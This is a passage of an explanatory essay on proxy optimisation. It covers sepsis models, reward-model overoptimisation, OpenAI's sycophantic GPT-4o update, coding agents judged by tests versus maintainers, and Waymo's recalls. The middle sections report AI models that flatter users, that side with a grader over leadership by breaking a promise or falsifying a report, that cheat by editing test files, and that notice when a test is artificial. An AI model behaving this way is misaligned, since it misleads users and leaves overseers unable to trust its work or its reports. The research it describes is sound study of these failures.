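Sepsis Watch, a neural network from Duke University in North Carolina, seems to have moved between hospitals much more easily. It was trained on Duke patients from 2014 and 2015. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments in Ohio, where its AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. At Duke, its AUROC had been 0.88 on held-out patients and 0.94 on later ones, according to the study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*.

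Valan and colleagues credit the diversity of the training patients, 30% of whom were Black. The model performed similarly for Black and White patients in Ohio, but the study did not compare it with a version trained on a less diverse group.

The setting is a likelier explanation. Sepsis Watch was tested only on people arriving at emergency departments, and only over their first 36 hours. Epic's version 2 scored 0.90 in emergency departments at Mass General Brigham, and Dutta and colleagues cite a test in another emergency department where version 1 scored 0.77 and version 2 scored 0.90. Much of the difference between 0.63 at Michigan and 0.92 in Ohio may therefore come from testing on different patients. The setting can't explain everything, because version 1 scored well below version 2 in the same department.

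The definition of sepsis probably also helped the model score 0.92 in Ohio. Valan and colleagues used fixed rules there instead of the hospitals' billing codes. A patient had sepsis if doctors ordered a blood culture and the records showed signs of both inflammation and organ damage, such as a heart rate above 90 and a creatinine level above 2.0. The model's inputs include vital signs and laboratory results, so part of its task is to predict when measurements it already receives will cross set limits, which are the same in Ohio as in North Carolina. But the blood culture depends on a doctor's suspicion, and the inputs include the medicines patients have received. Valan and colleagues did not repeat the test using only scores from before the first order, so some of that score may reflect what doctors already suspected.

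Sepsis Watch was not clearly better than Epic's version 2 at avoiding false alarms. When both were set to catch 60% of cases, Sepsis Watch's PPV was 16% to 24% across the four sites, compared with 13% to 26% for Epic's model. The department with the highest AUROC, 0.960, also had the lowest PPV. If the threshold there were set so that one alert in five was right, the model would catch only 27% of cases, compared with 76% at the largest department, where the AUROC was 0.919.

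*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes how Duke introduced Sepsis Watch and cautions that the study did not show how well the system works outside the emergency department. A direct comparison would run Sepsis Watch and Epic's model on the same patients, including those on wards and in intensive care, but Valan and colleagues did not have access to Epic's model.

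## Whether optimising a proxy harder helps or harms

The sepsis models only predicted their labels, whereas developers train chatbots and coding agents to produce outputs that score highly. Some researchers conclude from Goodhart's law that more optimisation will eventually do harm, although formal versions of the law allow both steady gains and collapse. Others reply that developers can keep improving the scoring by using more human judgements and larger scoring models. Experiments can test both claims by optimising a system harder in steps and checking whether its real quality rises with its score.

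### Training a chatbot on predicted approval

A company usually starts with a model that has learned to continue text, and trains it further on examples of good answers. People then look at pairs of answers to the same request and choose the better one. They cannot judge the millions of answers that the next stage needs, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores sets the predicted choice:

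$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

If answer a scores 2 and answer b scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer a 73% of the time.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a program shifts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the quantity that training maximises as

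$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the chatbot's answers y to requests x. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting chatbot, and β sets its size. To calculate the KL divergence, D_KL, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained chatbot is than the starting one to give each answer, and average this over the trained chatbot's answers. If the trained chatbot always gives an answer that the starting one gave one time in a hundred, the divergence is ln 100 ≈ 4.6. The divergence is a convenient measure of optimisation pressure.

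Developers can also optimise without changing the chatbot, by having it write n answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. This method, best-of-n, has a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

### A gold model in place of people

Testing whether high-scoring answers are really better would take a great many human judgements at every level of optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human judges with a "gold" model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised answers against a small model and scored the results with the gold model.

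The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{RL}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and β is unrelated to the penalty above. Under light optimisation, the βd term in the first formula is small, so quality rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2, which put the peak at about 1,400 answers.

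| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula based on experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The kind of luck that inflated the parcel drivers' scores can't explain the fall, because it only makes the gains smaller. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which heavy optimisation produces answers unlike any that the reward model learned from.

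Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, which supports the case for better proxies. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than guessing. Chatbots with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same divergence, so the larger one did not exploit the reward model more. This is mild evidence against the fear that more capable systems exploit a proxy faster, but the researchers tried only two sizes, and they say their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively. Penalising divergence did no better than stopping training early.

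### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. Suppose the quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the starting chatbot picks answers without regard to quality. If K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons, the average gain in true quality is at most

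$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new request. The gain therefore depends on whichever is smaller, the optimisation budget or the logarithm of the data.

The budget's limit on quality gains follows from an inequality in information theory. For any positive t, moving a distance K from the starting chatbot can raise average quality by at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

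The data set a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new request. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so no method can do better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N normally distributed values lies, on average, at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of falling back on an average answer.

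The table gives the data limit for 300,000 and 600,000 comparisons. The second value of p would apply if the data covered 1,000 kinds of request and each answer helped with only one kind.

| Comparisons | Highest possible gain, p = 1 | Highest possible gain, p = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 5.16σ | 3.58σ |
| 600,000 | 5.29σ | 3.77σ |
| Increase | 2.6% | 5.3% |

Doubling the data also raises the useful budget by ln 2 ≈ 0.69. For p = 1/1,000, the budget rises from 6.4 to 7.1, which is equivalent to choosing the best of about 3,300 answers instead of 1,600. Under this formula, the extra data don't help a developer who optimises lightly, because at K = 2 the limit is 2σ either way. The amount of data needed to raise the limit also grows quickly, and the firm would need about 6.5 × 10²² comparisons to double the limit of 5.16σ.

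Careful use of the data can get reasonably close to this upper bound. Comparing every pair among 774 answers takes about 299,000 comparisons and gives a complete ranking. If all the answers are relevant, the best one is on average about 3.2σ better than the mean.

This theory predicts that true quality levels off, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. If a reward model scored each answer at its expected true quality given the data, higher-scoring answers would be better on average, and optimising harder could never lower expected quality. Quality can therefore fall only if the reward model overrates some answers, as happens when they are unlike its training data.

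To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding new requests, 300 comparisons at a time. For each reward model they generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 fresh requests and recorded the highest gold score reached at any amount of optimisation. A curve of the form a + b√(ln M) accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. It accounted for about 95% when they made the gold model's choices noisy, which changed about a third of them.

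The fit clearly rules out gains in proportion to M or √M, which accounted for 57% and 80% of the variation with the smallest reward model. It separates √(ln M) from ln M much less well, at 99.2% against 99.0%, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. The constants a and b were also fitted to the data, so the experiment supports the shape of the law but not the size of the bound. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual chatbot training to future work.

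Both studies share a larger limitation, because another model judges the "true quality" in each. A small reward model may imitate a large model more easily than it imitates people. Gao and colleagues also point to a gap between the choices people make and what they actually want. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More human comparisons can't close this gap, since they only make the reward model better at predicting the choices of people who were fooled.

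### The GPT-4o update

A chatbot that flatters its users exploits the same gap. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its chatbots on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

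A small change in weight can have a large effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on thumbs, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9. With a 20% weight on thumbs, the frank answer scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. With a 50% weight, the flattering one scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5. Once the weight is above one third, further training makes flattery more common.

OpenAI's standard tests before release looked good, and a small user trial suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the users' reaction and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

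OpenAI had no release test for flattery, so it did not measure how often the model agreed with users who were wrong. The user trial did not measure this either, because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Like the new training signal, the trial measured approval, so it missed the same problem. Asking users a month later whether they still thought the advice was good might have provided an independent measure.

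The case is good evidence that a proxy can mislead both training and the final check. It is weaker evidence about optimisation pressure, because OpenAI changed the target instead of optimising the old one harder. The update also combined several changes, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment. Supporters of better proxies can fairly point out that the older mixture of signals had worked better, and that OpenAI's remedy was to add the missing test.

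### Code that passes its tests

When a program can check an answer, developers don't have to rely on opinions of it. They often train coding agents on problems that come with unit tests, short programs that run the new code and check its output. Unit tests don't reward flattery, but Wang and colleagues argue that the tests are still a narrow proxy because they reward a checkable result regardless of how the model reached it.

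The research organisation METR (2025) examined whether code that passes tests is also usable. It gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests, which the agent could not see, 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole task.

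A larger comparison, METR (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of 500 problems from real projects. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. For example, if a model passes the tests on 50% of problems and maintainers approve its code on 17%, its adjusted approval rate is 25%.

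After this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower when maintainers judged their code than when tests did, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code had poor style, but some broke other parts of the project or did not solve the problem. METR does not present this as a fixed limit on the models' ability, since they had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after comments.

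Whether the gap is growing matters more to the dispute over proxies than how large it is. Test scores improved faster than maintainers' approval by 9.6 points a year, as one would expect if developers were optimising for tests at the expense of everything else. But the standard error is 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects it reverses. The models also differed in far more than how hard developers had optimised them. METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research updates, includes no newer comparison of this kind up to 16 November 2026, so METR's work doesn't show how large the gap is for current models.

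Figures from everyday use look better, but they can reflect developers' corrections as well as the agents' work. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that projects on the website GitHub accepted about 80% of more than 25,000 changes that agents proposed between May and July 2025. In most cases, one developer corrected the agent's code before accepting it. The researchers did not track later bugs or reversals.

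UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports a Harvard study of more than 700 software companies by Fiona Chen and James Stratton. After companies introduced agents, they produced 30% more lines of code, but their rate of completing planned tasks and features did not change significantly. Reviewers asked for corrections almost twice as often, and submitted changes took 49% longer to reach the product. Completed features are a better measure than passed tests because no agent trains on them. The result can't show that training on tests caused the problem, since a shortage of reviewers would have a similar effect.

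Quality can also recover. In Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026), the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl describes how worthless AI-written security reports overwhelmed a project in 2025. By April 2026 these had stopped, and the project was getting many good reports, nearly all written with AI's help.

### Pleasing the grader

A model can also learn to aim for a high score from the program that grades its work, instead of aiming to do the task. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, this model behaves identically to one that aims to do the task, so neither the score nor a wider range of training tasks can distinguish them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

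They took a model and generated thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which describe the grader as preferring one style of code and OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on a set with the two preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. If R is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure is

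$$R(\text{grader prefers it, leadership opposes it}) - R(\text{leadership prefers it, grader opposes it})$$

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The documents must set the two preferences in conflict, because if they mentioned only the grader, a model might adopt its style on the reasonable guess that users like it too. To compare tasks, the researchers used the difference in log-odds, which still registers a change when a style is already very common or very rare. They tested the method on three models deliberately trained to please the grader, users and leadership respectively. It usually identified whom each model was trained to please, but sometimes failed on the model trained to please users.

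Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which had no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more and more as training went on. There was little change in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

One honesty test requires the model to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the job. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

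| Stage of training | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the documents describe leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewards. Late in training, the model mostly did what the grader rewarded, even when that meant breaking a promise that leadership wanted it to keep. The results were similar in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report.

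This is the most direct evidence here that optimisation pressure can damage something the score does not measure. However, the table's lowest figure, 9%, also comes from the late stage. The heavily trained model was the most honest of all when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. Someone who trusts better proxies can read this as proof that a good grader works, but the honesty would then depend on the model expecting a grader to check for it, and much real work has no grader or a careless one.

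The results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and the documents may have changed the models in ways that the researchers did not test. Two other models gave results in the same direction. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them on coding tasks marked by unit tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On one choice of style, the first model shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for its original version. The second shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its original version.

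### What would settle the question

Each kind of evidence so far has a limitation. Gao and colleagues varied the pressure in many small steps, but used a model's scores as the measure of true quality. METR used real maintainers, but compared different models instead of one model at different stages. OpenAI had data from real users, but for only one new version. Højmark and colleagues followed one model through training, but measured whom it sided with, not the quality of its work.

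A decisive experiment would save a coding model at, say, six stages of one training run, have maintainers judge its work from each stage without knowing which stage it came from, and record how often projects later had to reverse the changes. If approval rose with the test score throughout, optimising harder would have helped over that range. If approval levelled off or fell while the score kept rising, the point where they diverged would show where to stop. Repeating the run with a reward model trained on twice as many human comparisons would test whether the peak in approval moves as little as Aouad and colleagues predict.

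Such an experiment needs many judgements. If maintainers' acceptance rate fell from 40% at one stage to 35% at a later one, they would have to review about 1,500 changes from each stage for an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. METR's four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes in total.

The work should also come from real projects, because models increasingly notice when a test is artificial. In a study METR published in November 2026, AI agents explored 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were better than earlier ones at telling the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. Developers would also need to keep the outside measure out of training. If they used maintainers' approval to choose among hundreds of versions of a model, it would become another proxy, and they would need a new measure, such as bugs reported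 a year later, to check the chosen version.

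## Driverless cars: rare failures and the average safety record

Unlike maintainers' approval, which is only a proxy for what people want from code, an injury crash is itself something people want a driverless car to avoid. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026. In the same month, California barred the cars from its freeways because they kept driving into roadworks.

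Driverless cars can have a good average safety record despite rare failures if they drive well in ordinary traffic and badly in a few unusual scenes, which make up too little of their driving to affect the average much.

### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo compares its cars' injury crashes per mile with those of human drivers. If people have 4 injury crashes per million miles and the cars have 0.72, the cars have 82% fewer (0.72/4 = 0.18). Over 270 million miles, that would mean about 194 crashes instead of 1,080.

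The result depends on the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo uses the record of drivers in the areas where its cars operate, because some roads are more dangerous than others. It also raises the human rate to allow for crashes that people never report to the police. If the police heard of only two-thirds of human injury crashes, leaving out this correction would lower the human rate in the example to 2.7, and the reduction would still be 73%, compared with 82% with the correction.

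Outside support for Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers comes mostly from journalists. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites supporting analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports, from the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, that the cars' crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 because there were more of them on the road.

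The advantage has also been steady. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo recalls 1,200 self-driving cars following minor collisions* reported an 81% reduction in 2025, when the cars had covered 50 million miles.

### Five recalls

While the average stayed about the same, Waymo filed the five recalls in the table below with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety. In a recall of driverless cars, the company usually sends them new software or restricts where and when they drive, so the cars rarely have to go to a garage.

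| Filed | Cars | What the cars did | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped for a school bus, then moved off while its lights were still flashing | New software |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Detected flood water on a fast road and slowed without stopping | No driving where and when floods on fast roads are likely |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway work zones | Pause in freeway driving, then new software |
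| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off at a junction after losing sight of the police officer who had stopped them | New software |

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo restricted its cars the same day and was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the resulting recall.

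The June recall covered 13 entries into freeway work zones, which Waymo describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade said that there were signs and lights, and that the car sped up. Waymo stopped freeway driving, sent new software to every car between 16 and 29 June, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

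The same kind of failure returned in the autumn. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's article on the November filings, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, lists eight cases of cars entering closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive to keep them away from closures, but three more cars entered a coned-off work zone on 9 November.

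California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November after two incidents, described in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 5 November three cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that in such a "traffic break" a patrol car zigzags slowly across all the lanes with its lights on so that nobody can pass. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before moving to California, but slowed down the first time one happened.

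Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed the closed-lane recall. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. This is limited reassurance because there were only 11 entries. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of a collision, all 11 would be collision-free about 5% of the time.

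### Recognition and weighting

In the June filing, Waymo says a car might enter a work zone because it fails to recognise the zone or because it gives too much priority to avoiding other hazards. For the Phoenix cars, Waymo says only that they did not recognise the signs. For the Bay Area cars, it joins the two reasons with "and/or", so the filing doesn't show how many cars had each problem.

A much simplified driving program shows the difference. Suppose a slow truck is blocking the car's lane and cones close the next one. The program gives the next lane a probability q of being closed, and sets a penalty z for driving in a closed lane. Staying behind the truck has an expected penalty h. The car moves over if

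$$q \times z < h$$

| | Probability that the lane is closed (q) | Penalty for a closed lane (z) | Expected penalty for moving over | Penalty for staying (h) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working properly | 0.95 | 50 | 47.5 | 10 | Stays |
| Failure of recognition | 0.05 | 50 | 2.5 | 10 | Enters |
| Failure of weighting | 0.95 | 8 | 7.6 | 10 | Enters |

The two failures look the same from outside but need different repairs. Better recognition can't help in the last row, because even a program that is certain the lane is closed will enter it, since the penalty is 8 rather than 10. In the middle row, raising the penalty works only if it goes above 200. The car would then also stay behind the truck whenever it thought an open lane had a 5% chance of being closed, perhaps because of a stray cone.

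The June software improved the recognition of work zones and ranked them above other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it might already be in a work zone, which limits the damage if the first two changes fail.

Recognition failures fit the view that models learn the wrong pattern, or too narrow a one. The cones and signs were visible, whereas the parcel firm never recorded the roadworks. Weighting failures are closer to the problem of a badly chosen target. Moving away from a hazard is right on nearly every mile of freeway, just as walking is right for nearly every errand 50 metres away, so giving it too much priority does no harm until the adjacent lane is closed.

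The flooded road looks like a weighting failure, since the car detected the water and drove on. So do the school-bus cases, although the fault began elsewhere in the software. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars are designed not to block buses. This priority caused no trouble until a release in August 2025 changed the predictions it relied on about what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and moved the car to let the bus through while the bus's lights were still flashing.

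AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the hand-signal crash of 8 May. An officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. The car had recognised and obeyed the signal but did not keep to it once the officer was out of view, so the crash involved neither kind of failure. Waymo finished updating its cars to address this on 6 November and knows of no other collision with the same cause.

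### Whether the repairs transferred

The entries in October and November show that the June repair did not cover every closure. There are at least three possible reasons. The repair may have worked for closures like those in the spring but not for others, such as lanes closed by patrol cars or construction vehicles. A later software release may have undone part of the repair, as the August 2025 release disrupted the cars' behaviour around school buses. Or the repair may have made the cars less likely to enter any given closure while they encountered many more of them.

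The first possibility would be a failure of transfer in the strict sense, but it can't explain everything. The three cars on 9 November entered a zone marked with cones, as the seven cars had in May. The DMV also called the May and November incidents similar, and noted that the later ones came after Waymo had taken corrective action.

The three entries after 6 November are weaker evidence against the new limits than they seem, because entries come in groups. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, which is why there were five cars on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 5 November. If entries were independent, then at the earlier rate of eight in 37 days, three or more in the next three days would happen only about 3% of the time, which would suggest that the new limits had made no difference or made things worse. But if the three cars on 9 November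 met one closure, they count as one event, and one more event in three days is unremarkable.

Those limits keep cars away from closures only if the company knows where the closures are, and they don't test how a car behaves at an unexpected one. The flood restrictions had a similar gap. Waymo imposed them on 20 April, but in May it had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

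Waymo updated all its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 to repair the school-bus fault. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, knew of 20 violations by 5 December, the last of them after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations under review came after it.

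The repair may have removed only one of several causes. Waymo's engineers found the fault while investigating an increase in such violations, which implies that some had happened before the increase. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in that city since May 2025. Any that happened before the August release must have had a different cause.

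Waymo replies that its cars have received no citations around school buses since March 2026. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can be cited only if someone saw or filmed it.

A better test of a repair would use the method of the car-wash pairs. Engineers could set up closures with layouts they had not used while developing the repair, using cones, signs, patrol cars or parked machinery, and run each scene twice, once with the lane closed and once with it open. If the car stays out both times, the repair has only made it more cautious. Extra caution can also cause problems, as it did in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut turned off the traffic lights.

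Waymo's cars are programmed to treat a junction with a dead traffic light as one where everyone stops and takes turns. But on one day when traffic lights went out, many of the cars froze and asked for remote help, which was soon overloaded. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі замерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or more that day. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and people had to remove about 60 cars from the roads by hand.

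### Why the crash average cannot show this

Those stops and the 11 closed-lane entries would not necessarily appear in a count of injury crashes. They also happened after June 2026, when the data for the 82% figure end. Freeways can have contributed only a little to that figure. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that freeway rides began in November 2025, when the cars had already covered roughly half of the 270 million miles.

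Even a complete average would barely show such failures, just as a rising average hid groups of X-rays on which better models did worse. In the earlier example, the cars had 194 injury crashes over 270 million miles, and people had 1,080 over the same distance. Suppose the cars meet a closed lane once every 10,000 miles, or 27,000 times in total, and one entry in 50 injures somebody. The table would add those injuries to the 194.

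| Closures that the cars enter | Entries | Added injury crashes | Fewer injury crashes than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 27 | 0.5 | 82.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 270 | 5.4 | 81.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 2,700 | 54 | 77.0% |

A car that drives into one in ten closed lanes is plainly unfit for freeways, even though it has 77% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A narrower average can also hide a dangerous failure. While its cars were passing stopped school buses, Waymo could truthfully report 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, because none of those cars had hit a child.

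Waymo's defenders can accept all this and still argue that the average is what counts. In the example, the cars prevent nearly 900 injury crashes, far more than closed lanes cause even in the last row. A ban on freeway trips also sends some passengers back to human drivers, who crash more. This is a strong argument against taking the cars off the road altogether, and California left them on its city streets. It is a weaker argument for letting them keep driving into work zones, because a company can fix that fault or avoid work zones without giving up the other benefits. The risk also falls on road workers, who gain nothing from safer taxi rides elsewhere.

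### Failures per closure

To judge how well the cars handle closures, regulators need to know how often the cars enter a closure when they meet one, and how often people do. The published accounts of the recalls give only the number of entries. The table shows two invented histories that both fit the 13 entries in the spring and the 11 in the autumn. Suppose people drive into one closure in 1,000, or 0.1%.

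| | Closures met in spring | Cars' failure rate | Closures met in autumn | Cars' failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair worked | 2,000 | 0.65% | 22,000 | 0.05% |
| Repair did nothing | 2,000 | 0.65% | 1,700 | 0.65% |

In the first history, the June software cut the failure rate by a factor of 13 and made the cars twice as reliable as people, so the ban would look harsh. In the second, the software changed nothing and the cars are more than six times worse than people, so the ban would look overdue.

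Human drivers also enter coned-off areas by mistake. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) describes a Waymo that pulled into one near a freeway ramp. Human drivers and five other Waymos followed it in. One evening can't give an error rate for either group, but it shows why counting cars is misleading when one car's mistake leads others to follow.

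Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed how often people illegally pass school buses. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the new software had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect. Neither the recall filing nor Peña's statement gives a rate, so outsiders cannot check his claim against the violations that followed.

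Waymo's cars record their surroundings, but a count of the lane closures they recognised would leave out the ones they missed, which are the cases that matter. The count would have to come from road authorities' records of closed lanes, matched against the routes the cars drove. Cameras at a sample of the same closures could provide the rate for human drivers.

Showing that a repair works would also take many closures. If the cars passed 3,000 independent closures without entering one, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate would be about 1 in 1,000, the rate assumed here for human drivers. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on 30 November that Waymo had no fix yet for closed lanes. The company is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel who can take over if a car heads for the cones, so these tests could supply much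 of the evidence with less risk to road workers than driverless cars would pose.
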